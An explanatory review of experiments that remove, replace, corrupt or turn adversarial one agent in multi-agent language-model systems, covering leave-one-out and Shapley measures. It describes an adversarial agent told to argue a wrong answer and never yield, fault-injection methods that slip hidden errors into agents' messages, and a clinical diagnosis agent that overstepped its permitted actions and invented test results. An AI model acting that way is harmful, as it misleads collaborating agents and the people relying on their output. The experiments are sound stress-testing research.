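# Experiments that remove or corrupt one agent in a multi-agent language-model system

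## What does it mean to remove or corrupt one agent?

A multi-agent language-model system is software in which several language models, or several copies of one model, work on a task by sending one another text. One agent might plan a computer program, another write it and a third test it. Developers have built such systems for programming, research, medical consultation and office work. Researchers test them by disabling or damaging one agent and seeing how the rest perform. They may remove the agent, replace its underlying model, make it produce errors, or make it work against the others.

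Developers run these tests to find out which agents affect the result and how well a team performs when one of them fails. Researchers also want to know whether the agents are separable parts, meaning that changing one does not change how the others work (interventional modularity).

### Agents, pipelines and debates

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. It keeps no memory between calls and cannot act. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a model inside a loop: it reads the current state, chooses an action such as a web search, sees the result and chooses again. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent by four parts: the model, the tool calls it can make, its memory, and a rule that maps what it has seen so far to its next action. In a team, each agent also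 has a role prompt, which contains instructions to act as, for example, the reviewer. Agents that run on the same model, as all of them do in many of the experiments, can therefore still differ in their instructions, tools and histories.

Yang, Thakur and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Division of Labor* that a role prompt is only text, so a model may keep to its assigned job or solve the whole problem. They studied teams of a planner, an executor and a reviewer, and checked whether all three proposed a final answer on the first pass. When they do, the team is really three solvers in a row. Removing "the planner" may therefore leave other agents that also plan.

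In a pipeline, each agent finishes its part and passes the result to the next. *PublicAgent* (Montazeri, Feng and Sha, 2025) describes a pipeline that answers questions from public datasets. The first agent clarifies the question (turning "adults", for example, into people aged 18 and over), the second finds a dataset, the third writes and runs the analysis code, and the last writes a report.

In a debate, all the agents work on the same question. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) describes the usual procedure. Each agent first answers alone, with reasons. It then receives the others' answers alongside its own and writes an updated one, and this repeats for a fixed number of rounds (two in the paper's experiments). A majority vote then selects the most frequent final answer. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) compares debate with a baseline that skips it and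 takes a vote over the agents' first, independent answers.

### Who can send messages to whom

The pattern of permitted messages is the team's topology. Four patterns come up most often:

- Linear: messages go one way along a chain, from A to B to C, as in a simple pipeline.
- Flat, or decentralised: every agent exchanges messages with every other. The debates described above are flat.
- Centralised: one agent, the orchestrator, exchanges messages with each worker, and the workers have no channel to one another.
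- Independent: the agents work alone, and a final step combines their outputs or picks one.

Some teams combine these structures. Kim and colleagues include a hybrid, a centralised team with added links between the workers. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compares linear and flat teams with hierarchical ones, where a higher-level agent sits above others that may also talk among themselves.

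An orchestrator assigns the work and assembles the result. In the centralised teams in *Agents That Matter* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the orchestrator has no tools for acting on the task. It gives each worker a subtask, reads the workers' findings, sends them short messages between rounds, decides when to stop and writes the final answer. Anthropic's commercial product Claude Research also uses an orchestrator. Its lead agent analyses the user's request, devises a strategy and launches several subagents that search in parallel, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents*.

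Teams described as independent can combine their agents' outputs in different ways. In Kim and colleagues' independent teams, the final step joins the outputs without comparing them. In Lu and colleagues' version, the system returns the first successful attempt, if any. Under that rule, losing an agent can only hurt performance on tasks that none of the others would have solved, so the rule partly determines the result before the experiment starts.

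### Four ways to alter an agent

Suppose a town council wants a short report on whether more people cycle to work than ten years ago. A researcher agent searches for figures and writes notes with sources. A writer agent turns the notes into a report. A checker agent uses its own search tool to compare the report with the sources, then approves the report or sends it back. This design is ordinary. In each experiment below, the experimenter alters the researcher but leaves the writer's and checker's models, prompts and tools unchanged.

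Removal, or ablation, means running the system without the researcher, so the writer gets the council's question but no notes. The experimenter learns whether the team can do without that agent and everything removed with it, which is often more than its role. In Lu and colleagues' programming team, for example, only the agent named Coder can edit the solution, so removing it leaves the team unable to write a program. A centralised team may not run at all without its orchestrator. Some researchers score such a team zero, but Lu and colleagues object that this can confuse an agent's contribution to the task with its part in keeping the software running.

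Removing an agent usually changes the budget too, because a smaller team makes fewer calls to the model. Yang and colleagues count a component as "load-bearing" only if the team reliably does worse without it on the same budget of calls and information. In their own experiments, they keep all three agents and remove only the role instructions. Because the role prompts also carried the evaluator's feedback to the agents, deleting them without providing another route for the feedback would have removed it as well.

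Replacement changes the model that plays the researcher but keeps the role's prompt, tools and links. Lu and colleagues ran their main teams on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and used the same company's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B as the substitute. The writer would still receive notes, but they might be better or worse. Replacement shows how much the result depends on having the original model in that role rather than the chosen substitute, so the same role can look vital if the substitute is very weak and unimportant if it is nearly as good as the original.

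A faulty agent makes errors but isn't trying to persuade anyone. Huang and colleagues create such agents in two ways. Their AutoTransform method has a language model rewrite the agent's instructions so that it still does its job but introduces mistakes that are hard to spot. AutoInject leaves the agent unchanged and corrupts its outgoing messages. Experimenters can set the probability that a message gets errors (1 by default) and the share of its lines or sentences that become wrong (0.2 by default). With these defaults, every ten-line set of notes from the researcher would reach the writer with two false lines. AutoInject lets experimenters control the number of errors, whereas an agent with rewritten instructions may make many or none. Huang and colleagues altered one agent at a time, without telling the others, to see whether the rest of the team would catch and repair the errors.

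An adversarial agent, by contrast, has a goal. In *MultiAgent Collaboration Attack* (Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues, 2024), one agent in each debate received a wrong answer, instructions to convince the others of it, and a reminder after every round not to give way. The council's researcher would now be told to get the report to say that cycling has declined, and would argue back when the checker objected. Such experiments measure how far one determined agent can pull the others away from a right answer.

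In a debate, the adversary also votes, which complicates the measurement. With three agents, one wrong vote is certain from the start, so the group can lose accuracy even if no other agent changes its answer. Amayuelas and colleagues measure the change in the group's accuracy between the first and last rounds, with the adversary present in both. This largely removes the effect of the adversary's own vote and leaves the effect of its arguments.

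### When the checker starts doing research

In the team without a researcher, the writer has no notes, so it drafts from what the model remembers, and the draft contains figures without sources. The checker must compare every figure with a source. It finds none, so it runs its own searches and sends back the correct figures, which the writer puts in. The checker's weights and prompt are the same, but it acts differently because it read a different draft. This is called in-context adaptation. When it makes up part of the loss, it is called compensation.

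Some invented numbers show why this is a problem. Say the intact team scores 80 out of 100 on a set of such reports, and the team without a researcher scores 74. The leave-one-out effect is the altered team's score minus the intact team's:

74 − 80 = −6

The six-point drop could understate the researcher's contribution. The team might have scored 50 if the checker had only checked, in which case losing the researcher lowered the score by 30 points and the checker's searches recovered 24. The score of 74 is equally compatible with a researcher who never contributed much. It comes from a re-run comparison, in which the remaining agents respond afresh. A frozen comparison, which holds their recorded messages fixed, is one way to try to distinguish the two explanations.

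The other agents can adapt to any of the four interventions, but their adaptation may not help. A checker that finds two false figures may check the rest more carefully. However, a writer that receives a false claim stated confidently may base a whole section on it.

Real agents sometimes behave like this checker. In *Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?*, El Kandoussi (2026) put seven different models in a group chat to work on a project brief, together with an eighth that its provider had retired. Every call to the eighth returned a shutdown notice, which the whole group could see. The prompts gave each agent its name and the names of the others, but no instructions for what to do if one failed. The other agents reacted to the absence 13 times, across 6 of the 21 baseline runs. Eight times they only noted that the model was missing, twice they took over its work, and three times they divided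 its tasks among the group. So takeovers can happen unprompted, but they were rare in this setting, even with the failure visible to everyone. El Kandoussi did not measure whether the takeovers improved the group's work.

### What researchers measure

The final score is only one of several outcomes worth recording:

- Task success is usually the share of tasks that the team gets right. For open-ended work it may be a rating: Montazeri and colleagues average marks from 1 to 10 for factual consistency, completeness, relevance and coherence.
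- Cost covers tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), calls to the model, or money. A team may keep its score after losing an agent only because the others now do more work.
- The number of rounds shows whether the team takes longer to finish or to agree.
- Each remaining agent's accuracy can fall while the group's vote still comes out right.
- Changes of answer show who influenced whom. Wynn and colleagues sort every agent's move between rounds into right to right, right to wrong, wrong to right and wrong to wrong. Amayuelas and colleagues track how many of the others share the adversary's answer.

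Yang and colleagues also measure recovery, the share of problems with a wrong first answer that the team still solves. If an intervention changes which problems get a wrong first answer, the intact and altered teams are recovering from different sets of failures, so their recovery rates are not strictly comparable.

All of these numbers vary from run to run, even when nobody has altered anything. Language models normally choose each token partly at random. Setting the "temperature" to zero makes the model always choose the most likely token, but small rounding differences and the way servers batch requests still make runs diverge. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran single coding agents ten times each on 500 programming tasks. An agent's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and setting the temperature to zero did not eliminate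 the difference. Runs often diverged within the first few per cent of their tokens and then went on to different solutions.

Scores can vary much more on individual tasks. *SaaS-Bench* (2026) reports a Qwen model scoring 0.80 on one attempt at an expenses task and 0.10 on another. In Wiedmann and colleagues' tests of single agents on scientific work, about 54% of the variance in scores came from repeating the same configuration rather than from changing it. Team scores also vary between repeats. When Lu and colleagues repeated removal experiments on a planning benchmark at temperature zero, the reduced teams' scores correlated at only 0.76 to 0.86 between repeats.

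The intact system's score varies from run to run, so an experimenter who runs the intact and altered systems once each cannot tell whether a difference in score comes from the change to the agent or from chance. Repeated runs of the intact system show how much its score varies. They are just as necessary for interpreting changes in behaviour. If the checker already runs extra searches in one out of five intact runs, an extra search after the researcher is removed is weak evidence that the checker has adapted.

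Bjarnason and colleagues found standard deviations of about 1.5 points between runs in several configurations. By a rough calculation, the difference between two single runs then has a standard deviation of 1.5 × √2, or about 2.1 points, so a drop of three points could easily be chance. Averaging ten runs on each side reduces that standard deviation to about 0.7 points, but using fewer tasks increases it. Lu and colleagues estimated each agent's effect from 100 tasks and three runs. If the noise per task were similar there, the standard deviation would be about 2.7 points, and an effect of two or three points for a single agent would be hard to distinguish from no effect.

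## How much does performance fall when one agent is removed?

Removing one agent can eliminate nearly all of a team's score, leave it unchanged, or raise it. The effect depends largely on whether another agent has the same tools and whether the software still runs. Lu and colleagues' experiments show this range most clearly because they varied both the task and the topology.

### Four benchmarks, four topologies

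They built a team of specialised workers for each of four benchmarks and gave each worker a role and a list of permitted tools.

| Benchmark | Task | Workers | Who holds which tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlanCraft | Craft items in a Minecraft-like environment, or recognise that an item is impossible to make | 5 | Two agents have all the crafting tools, and only one of them can declare a task impossible |
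| WorkBench | Handle office requests about calendars, projects, web analytics, customer records and email | 5 | Three agents each cover one area; two identical agents cover customer records and email |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Answer hard research questions from a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents | 4 | Every agent has every tool |
| LiveCodeBench | Write programs that solve competition problems | 4 | Only the Coder can edit the program, and only the Tester can run it |

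Each team ran in the independent, decentralised, centralised and hybrid topologies and was scored on task success. All agents used GPT-5.4 with medium reasoning effort, and teams whose members communicated had at most five rounds. Lu and colleagues used 100 tasks per benchmark to estimate each agent's effect and a separate 200 to test the effect of acting on those estimates. They ran every configuration three times. Counting each agent once per topology gives 80 cases.

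Each agent's tool list limits how far it can adapt when another agent is removed. No other agent can do the Coder's work, but any agent in the BrowseComp-Plus team can run the searches a missing agent would have run.

### Leave-one-out effects and Shapley values

Let v(S) be the score of a team made up of the agents in the set S, and let N be the full team. In this notation, the leave-one-out effect of agent i is

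LOO(i) = v(N without i) − v(N)

Removing one agent measures its contribution only with all the others present, so the drop in performance can understate that contribution when another agent can do the same job.

Suppose a team has two identical agents, A and B, and scores 0.6 with either one or both. If the experimenter removes A, B still does the work, so the leave-one-out effect of A is 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. The same is true of B. Neither agent appears to matter, yet removing both reduces the score to zero. *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI* (2024) describes the same problem for training data: if two copyright owners hold nearly identical works, removing either one's data hardly changes the model, so both get a score near zero.

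The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 as a way to divide the gains from cooperation, tests an agent in teams of every size. Imagine the agents joining an empty team one at a time in random order. An agent's Shapley value is the average rise in the score at the moment it joins:

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of agents, |S| is the number of agents in S, and the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. The fraction is the probability that exactly the agents in S joined before i.

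A and B can join in two orders. A raises the score from 0 to 0.6 if it joins first and adds nothing if it joins second. Its Shapley value is the average of these two contributions, (0.6 + 0) / 2 = 0.3, and B's is the same. The two values add up to 0.6, the full team's score. Shapley values always add up to the full team's score when an empty team scores zero, but leave-one-out effects may not.

The Shapley value has a blind spot of its own. In each of these two-agent teams, both agents have a Shapley value of 0.3:

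| Relation between the agents | A alone | B alone | Both | LOO of each | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either can do the whole job | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Each does a separate part | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | −0.3 | 0.3 |
| Neither can do anything alone | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0.3 |

A developer who wants to save money by cutting one agent needs the leave-one-out effect, because the Shapley value does not show whether the system would work just as well without that agent or collapse. The Shapley value is better for dividing credit among the agents or for finding out whether an agent would matter if others failed.

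Neither measure removes the adaptation problem. In the first row of the table, B compensates perfectly for A, so the leave-one-out effect is zero. Shapley values also come from re-runs, in which the members of each reduced team generate new responses. To avoid this, *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Jiang, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) traces each agent's contribution through a single recorded run.

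### What removal cost the GPT-5.4 teams

Lu and colleagues reverse the sign of Shapley values, so each value gives the average change in the score when an agent is removed. On this measure, removal lowered success in 73 of the 80 cases (91%) and raised it by at most 1.7 percentage points in the other seven. The median change was small, at 2.6 points regardless of direction.

A few agents accounted for much of the loss. In all eight centralised and hybrid teams, removing the orchestrator reduced performance the most, by 16 to 34 percentage points. Removing the Coder from the LiveCodeBench team reduced performance by 62 points in the independent topology and 64 in the decentralised one. The LiveCodeBench teams solved roughly 64% of their problems, so the Coder gets almost all the credit. In the independent topology, this follows from the design, because each agent works on its own copy of the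 program and only the Coder can write one. On PlanCraft, most of the workers' credit went to the two agents with all the crafting tools. These results therefore reflect how the experimenters assigned the tools as well as how well each agent used them.

The median of 2.6 points is about the size of the noise estimated earlier for a single leave-one-out effect on 100 tasks, but a Shapley value is less noisy because it averages many comparisons. By the same rough calculation, its standard deviation in a team of five would be about 0.9 points. Of the 80 values, 73 indicate that removal hurts, which is hard to attribute to chance. The seven small gains could easily be noise.

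### When a smaller team does better

Gains were larger when Lu and colleagues started from the full team and chose which agent to drop. They ranked the agents by leave-one-out effect on the first 100 tasks, removed the one whose removal gave the best score, and ran the reduced team on the other 200. Testing on the same 100 tasks would have tended to overstate the gain, because the best of five noisy estimates is usually too high.

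On WorkBench, the reduced teams' success rate rose by 3.5 points on average, and they used 26.5% fewer tokens. Across all four benchmarks, the success rate rose or held steady in 12 of the 16 combinations of benchmark and topology. The largest gains were 8 points for the decentralised WorkBench team and 6 points on LiveCodeBench. On BrowseComp-Plus, however, the teams whose members communicated lost between 1 and 4 points.

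The pattern also held for other models. With Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on PlanCraft, DeepSeek V4 Flash on WorkBench and GPT-5 mini on BrowseComp-Plus, dropping the best candidate raised success in 83% of the combinations, by an average of 6.4 points. Two DeepSeek teams with orchestrators gained about 15 points each. The PlanCraft teams with orchestrators were the main exception and got worse with every removal.

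Removing an agent hurts performance in 91% of cases, yet most teams include an agent that can be spared, because the two results come from different comparisons. The 91% comes from averages over teams of every size, including pairs and single agents, where any loss is serious. The second experiment considers only full teams of four to six agents and looks at the most dispensable agent in each.

It is less clear why removing an agent would improve a team's performance. WorkBench grades the final state of the office databases, so two agents that both act on one request could spoil a correct result. One of the orchestrator's jobs in that team is to stop the two identical agents from duplicating each other's actions. This explanation fits the GPT-5.4 teams, where the gain on WorkBench was largest without an orchestrator, but it fits the DeepSeek teams poorly, because their largest gains came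 with one.

Removing more agents soon stopped being worthwhile. With the GPT-5.4 teams, further removals reduced token use by 60 to 89%, but success fell by 10 to 24 points on WorkBench and by up to 8 on PlanCraft. On LiveCodeBench it fell by at most 3 points, presumably because the Coder was ranked last for removal.

### Where the two measures agree

Lu and colleagues compared the agent rankings given by leave-one-out effects and Shapley values using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation, averaged over benchmarks and topologies, ranged from 0.66 to 0.82 across four kinds of intervention and was highest for removal.

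Some of that agreement is easy to achieve, because if a team cannot work without its Coder or orchestrator, both measures will rank that agent first. When Lu and colleagues recalculated the Shapley values with the essential agent always present, the correlation among the other agents dropped by 0.113 on average.

On WorkBench, the rankings diverged. The correlation for removal was 0.50 in the independent topology and 0.10 in the decentralised one. The figures for the DeepSeek teams were similar, at 0.36 and 0.10. Lu and colleagues trace the disagreement to the two identical agents for customer records and email, which are a real example of A and B above. Either agent is useful in a smaller team, but adding the second brings no gain when the first is already there.

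Duplication can't be the whole explanation, because most of the WorkBench agents had leave-one-out effects near zero, and three of the five had no duplicate. For the DeepSeek teams, Lu and colleagues add that the full team's score had levelled off, which made the workers' contributions hard to tell apart. When several effects are close to zero, noise can determine their order. A rank correlation over only five agents is also fragile, because swapping only first and last place in one ranking lowers it from 1 to −0.6.

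The disagreement between the leave-one-out and Shapley rankings made little practical difference to which agents were worth changing. Lu and colleagues altered agents one after another, following each measure's ranking, and averaged the success rate over all the steps. The average for the leave-one-out order was only 0.004 below that for the Shapley order, and a typical average was 0.38.

Leave-one-out testing is also cheaper. A team of five requires 6 configurations, compared with 31 for the Shapley value. For removal, the Shapley calculation used only 2.2 to 3.3 times as many tokens, because many of the extra configurations are small teams that use few tokens. On PlanCraft, it cost about $705 per run, compared with $213 for leave-one-out testing. Asking a language model to imagine the result of a removal cost even less, but its estimates were unreliable.

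Leave-one-out effects seem good enough for deciding which agent to cut. But they are poor evidence that an agent contributes nothing, and a developer who removed every agent whose effect is zero could be left without a working system.

### Agents that the system cannot run without

When a team can no longer run without a particular agent, its low score after that agent is removed reflects how the agents are connected as well as the removed agent's skill. In the GPT-5.4 teams, removing the orchestrator lowered performance by 16 to 34 points on the Shapley measure, but changing only the orchestrator's underlying model had little effect, so most of the loss seems to come from its position in the system.

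One response is to give a score of zero to a team that can no longer function. *HiveMind* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does this for a stock-trading team of seven agents. Three analysts read market data, three other agents use the analysts' summaries to make an optimistic, a pessimistic and a neutral case, and a trader makes the decision. The seven agents can form 128 teams, counting the empty one. The 64 teams without the trader automatically score zero, so half of the scores used to calculate the trader's Shapley value depend only on its place at the end of the chain. This placement therefore heavily influences the value.

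Xia and colleagues score the teams by the Sharpe ratio, which is the return above a risk-free rate divided by the variability of returns. A team that cannot trade scores zero, so it ranks above a team that loses money, whose ratio is negative. This is awkward because the penalty for a missing trader then varies with how profitable the other agents' advice would have been, though ranking inaction above a loss may be sensible in finance.

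Other researchers don't remove the agents that a system needs to work. Ma, Qian and colleagues (2025) tested *AutoData*, a system that collects datasets from the web using eight agents, divided into a manager, a research squad and a development squad. They found that removing certain agents produced "unworkable codes", so in every test they kept the manager, the agent that browses the web and the agent that writes the program. One test removed the rest of the research squad (the planning, tool and blueprint agents), and another removed the rest of the development squad (the testing and validation agents). Both reduced systems performed worse and cost less. Because each test removed several agents at once, the results don't show how much of the drop is due to any one of them. The experiment also doesn't estimate the effect of removing the three agents that were kept, which are probably the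 ones that matter most.

Pei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-of-Action*, made a similar choice with a system that diagnoses faults in cloud software. They removed each of three advisory agents in turn but always kept the main agent and the agent that writes code. The tests used an old model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, but the results still illustrate how agents can depend on one another. Average accuracy on 90 incidents was 54.1% for the full system and fell to 33.7%, 34.4% or 35.0%, depending on which adviser was removed. The three drops add up to about 59 points, more than the full system's score, so they cannot be separate shares of it. As in the last row of the two-agent table, part of what each adviser contributes depends on the others being there.

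### What takes the missing agent's place

A third approach replaces the removed agent with a simple substitute so that the software keeps running. The measured loss then depends on how good the substitute is.

The fall in performance may depend partly on what replaces the removed agent. *MA-CoNav* (2026) describes a team of agents that steers a robot according to spoken-style instructions. The experimenters replaced each removed agent with the simplest direct logic. Without the planner, the original instructions went straight to the rest of the system, and the success rate fell to 5.2%. In *SURGENT* (2026), a system that assists surgical teams, removing the planner lowered one of the main scores only from 93.1% to 90.2%. That system lost its separate planning stage but still produced a surgical plan directly from the task description, whereas the robot team had no planning left. The tasks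 also differ, so we can't tell from these two figures how much of the gap comes from the substitute.

Removing a coordinator does not always cause the largest loss. In *MA-CoNav*, removing the master agent lowered performance by about 6 points, compared with 8 to 10 points for removing the memory agent or the reflection mechanism. Removing orchestrators from the GPT-5.4 teams, by contrast, led to heavy losses. The largest drop in *MA-CoNav* came from removing the robot's control agent, which left a success rate of 0% because nothing else could make the robot navigate.

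*Transforming Monolithic Foundation Models into Embodied Multi-Agent Architectures for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) presents a system called InteractGen and tests it by removing one agent at a time, with another agent, the Assigner, taking over the missing role using a minimal extra prompt. The success rate fell from 0.68 to 0.45 without the planner and to between 0.58 and 0.61 without one of the others. The system therefore kept about two-thirds of its original success rate in the worst case and at least 85% in the rest, which supports a weaker claim than the paper's conclusion that each agent has an "irreplaceable capability".

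Montazeri and colleagues removed one specialist agent at a time from PublicAgent, a four-stage pipeline for answering questions about public data, and kept the orchestrator "to fill the gap". They tested five models on 50 questions, and a separate language model made blind comparisons of the full and reduced systems' reports. The reduced system lost 76 to 100% of the comparisons without its analysis agent, depending on the model, and 79.5 to 98% without the agent that finds datasets.

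Two equally good systems would each lose about half the time, so the reduced system is clearly worse in these comparisons. But a loss rate measures only how often one report was better, not by how much. A system that was slightly worse on every question would lose every comparison, as would one that produced nothing.

Keeping the orchestrator also changes what the experiment measures. It compares a specialist with a generalist orchestrator told to do the same job. If the orchestrator does it well, the drop in performance will understate how much the team depends on that work being done. The result is still useful to a developer deciding whether to add a specialist, because the realistic alternative is to have the orchestrator do the work.

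The judge's explanations suggest that the orchestrator could make up for the loss of some agents but not others. Without the analysis or dataset-finding agent, the system often produced no meaningful output. Without the agent that clarifies the question or the one that writes the report, it usually still delivered a report, but with less detail or weaker logic. Tools may account for part of this difference. Only the analysis agent normally runs code, and if the orchestrator had no access to that tool, it could not have done the calculations however well it understood them.

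The effects also differed by criterion. With GPT-4o mini, the full system beat the version without an analysis agent on completeness in 88% of comparisons, but on factual consistency in only 42%. A win rate below 50% means that the judge more often favoured the reduced system. This is evidence against the interpretation of Montazeri and colleagues, who take the 42% as a sign that this model depends on the analysis agent for accuracy. Under the rubric, the judge had to choose the report with fewer internal contradictions, and a report with little analysis has fewer claims that could contradict one another.

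## Does replacing an agent give the same result as removing it?

Replacing an agent usually doesn't give the same result as removing it. Replacement keeps the role, its tools and its message links, so the score changes only if the new model does the job differently. Removal also tests whether the team can work without the role.

The links still work because the agents exchange text, which any language model can read. Some systems instead pass internal numerical representations between agents, and a new model may be unable to use them. *LatBridge* (2026) deals with this by placing another model, with trained interfaces, between the two agents.

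### Replacing GPT-5.4 with GPT-OSS-120B

Lu and colleagues applied both interventions to the same 16 teams. The table gives their results as Shapley values.

| | Removing the agent | Replacing its model |
|---|---|---|
| Median size of the effect, ignoring its direction | 2.6 points | 1.2 points |
| Share of cases in which success rose | 9% | 46% |
| Effect for orchestrators | −34 to −16 points | −4 to +3 points |

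Most agents could therefore run on GPT-OSS-120B with little change in the team's success. The gains in 46% of cases are not good evidence that the substitute was better in those cases, because noise alone would produce gains about half the time. The median effect of 1.2 points is not much larger than the noise of about 0.9 points estimated earlier for a Shapley value.

The clearest losses came in roles that depend heavily on the model's ability. Replacing the Coder lowered success on LiveCodeBench in all four topologies, and replacing the PlanCraft agent that can declare a task impossible was harmful in several. *Minos* (2026), a system that traces security events back through computer records, shows a similar pattern. When the experimenters changed only the model that writes database queries, a small coding model often wrote invalid queries, which caused many retries.

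The small effect for orchestrators may not apply to every agent that assembles a final answer. In *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026), one agent reads several complete attempts at a task and produces a solution from them. Giving only that agent a stronger model generally improved the results. GPT-OSS-120B may already have been good enough to coordinate Lu and colleagues' teams.

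The choice of model can still matter to the whole team when replacing a single agent has little effect. When Lu and colleagues replaced the one agent whose replacement looked most promising, success rose or held steady in 15 of the 16 teams. When they replaced every agent, success fell by 18 to 22 points in the decentralised PlanCraft team and the hybrid LiveCodeBench team. One possible reason is that the remaining GPT-5.4 agents can correct a single weaker one. On WorkBench, replacing one to three agents also made the teams do more work, increasing token use by 19 to 73% while success rose by 1.5 to 6.5 points.

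The substitute can adapt too. In *New Model, Old Habits*, Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026) switched the model behind a single agent partway through a series of linked tasks, such as buying compatible products. A small model, Qwen3.5-4B, did about 35 points better on the remaining shopping tasks when it inherited the history of the larger Qwen3.5-27B than when it had done the earlier tasks itself. It also picked up some of the larger model's habits, such as writing more detailed search queries.

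Some of that gain came from inheriting better purchases. But when Choi and colleagues compared only runs with the same earlier successes and failures, histories from stronger models still generally helped across the tasks and models they tested. A weak substitute in a team also reads text by stronger models, so it may do better than it would alone.

The result also depends on the substitute. In a further test on PlanCraft, Lu and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with five smaller open-weight models in turn. When three agents were replaced, the team stayed near its original score with Llama 3.1 8B but lost 5 or 6 points with Qwen3 models of 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The smallest substitute, Llama 3.2 3B, produced almost no useful actions, so replacing an agent with it was much like removing the agent.

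### How evenly the effects are spread

To measure whether a few agents account for most of the effect, Lu and colleagues used normalised Shannon entropy. They first ignore the sign of each agent's Shapley value and divide it by the team's total:

p(i) = |φ(i)| / Σ |φ(j)|

These shares add up to 1. With n agents, the entropy is

H = −(1 / log n) × Σ p(i) log p(i)

The entropy is 0 if one agent accounts for the whole effect and 1 if all agents have equal shares. In a team of four, shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give an entropy of about 0.68.

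Replacement spread the effects more evenly than removal in all eight teams with an orchestrator, which fits the heavy losses from removing the orchestrator. In the centralised PlanCraft team, entropy was 0.58 for removal and 0.93 for replacement, and in the hybrid team it was 0.60 and 0.82.

The pattern doesn't hold for teams without an orchestrator. Replacement gave the more even spread in only three of those eight teams, and entropy fell from 0.71 to 0.47 in the decentralised PlanCraft team. Even among the eight teams with an orchestrator, replacement gave the more even spread in only six when entropy was calculated from leave-one-out effects.

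Entropy also does not measure the size of the effects. It is 1 when replacing any of five agents changes the score by one point, up for some agents and down for others, and it is also 1 when removing any of five agents lowers the score by 20 points. Because many replacement effects are close to zero, some of the apparent evenness may be noise.

### Importance depends on the change and on the outcome

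Lu and colleagues also used a program to rewrite the agents' prompts, which produced yet another ranking. An agent can be essential and still have little room for improvement. Removing the LiveCodeBench Coder from the teams without an orchestrator lowered the score by more than 60 points, but giving it a better prompt raised the score by only 2 or 3.

This affects how developers should choose which agent to work on. Xia and colleagues' HiveMind uses the effects of removing agents to decide whose prompt to improve. When Lu and colleagues improved one agent's prompt per team, the average success rate was 44.2% when they chose the agent by the effects of removal and 48.0% when they chose it by the leave-one-out effect of the new prompt.

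An agent's importance can also depend on which outcome is measured, even when the intervention is the same. Lu and colleagues showed this with MDTeamGPT, a simulated medical team. A triage doctor assigns each case to specialists, who discuss it over several rounds while a lead physician summarises. One reviewer then extracts the reasoning for use in future cases, and another checks the advice for safety and ethics. Lu and colleagues ran all the agents on GPT-5 mini, then switched one role at a time to Qwen 3.5 27B. They measured diagnostic accuracy on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, and ethical reasoning on MedEthicsQA.

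Ranking the agents by how replacing their models affected accuracy gave nearly the opposite order to ranking them by the effect on ethics. Replacing the specialists' model slightly lowered accuracy but raised the ethics score by 6 points, the largest gain for any role. The safety reviewer was an exception because replacing its model lowered both scores, accuracy by 1 point and ethics by 8.

Lu and colleagues then replaced the models behind three roles at the same time: the specialists, the triage doctor and the reviewer that extracts reasoning. The ethics score rose by 4 points, and diagnostic accuracy held steady. Removing three agents, also chosen by their effect on ethics, lowered the ethics score by 4.6 points and slightly reduced accuracy. When an agent is removed, the system loses whatever its role contributes to ethical reasoning, but a replacement still fills the role and may perform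 it better.

These differences are small and come from small tests. The audit used 100 MedQA questions, so a change of 1 point is one answer. The MedEthicsQA test used 200, so a gain of 4 points is about eight answers if all count equally. The paper doesn't mention testing the chosen agents on separate questions. If the same questions were used to choose the agents and to measure the gain, the gain is probably overstated.

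The general point doesn't depend on these numbers, because the same change to an agent can raise one score and lower another. Suppose the council's new researcher reports only official statistics. The report might become more accurate but less complete, so the original researcher would look harmful when judged by accuracy and valuable when judged by completeness.

### A team built from the best component for each step

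If agents can be replaced separately, a developer might choose the best model for each role and combine them. Bedi, Mlauzi and colleagues (2025) tried this in *The Optimization Paradox in Clinical AI Multi-Agent Systems*, using 2,400 real patient cases. All the patients came to an emergency department with abdominal pain and had one of four conditions, including appendicitis and pancreatitis. One agent requested examinations and tests, a second marked laboratory values as high, normal or low, and a third ranked the possible diagnoses.

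Bedi and colleagues set aside 20 cases for developing prompts and split the rest into two halves of 1,190. On the first half, eight models each performed all three steps alone. GPT-4o scored best on gathering information, GPT-4.1 on interpreting laboratory values and Gemini 2.0 Flash on diagnosis. The researchers combined these three into a "Best of Breed" team and used the second half to compare it with 25 other teams and the eight single models.

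The Best of Breed team gave the correct diagnosis in 67.7% of cases, compared with 77.4% for the best team and 75.6% for the best single model. The best team used Gemini 2.0 Flash for the first two steps and GPT-4o for diagnosis. The gap of nearly 10 points between the two teams is statistically significant (95% confidence interval 7.1 to 12.4 points). Yet Best of Breed interpreted 85.5% of laboratory values correctly, more than most of the other teams.

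The errors began with missing information. Best of Breed's gathering agent stopped too early in 84 cases, compared with 23 for the best team. The diagnosis agent tried to order tests in 165 cases, although it was not allowed to, and invented test results equally often. The best team invented results in only 5 cases. The diagnosis agent seems to have adapted to incomplete notes, but it could not get the missing information and made the outcome worse.

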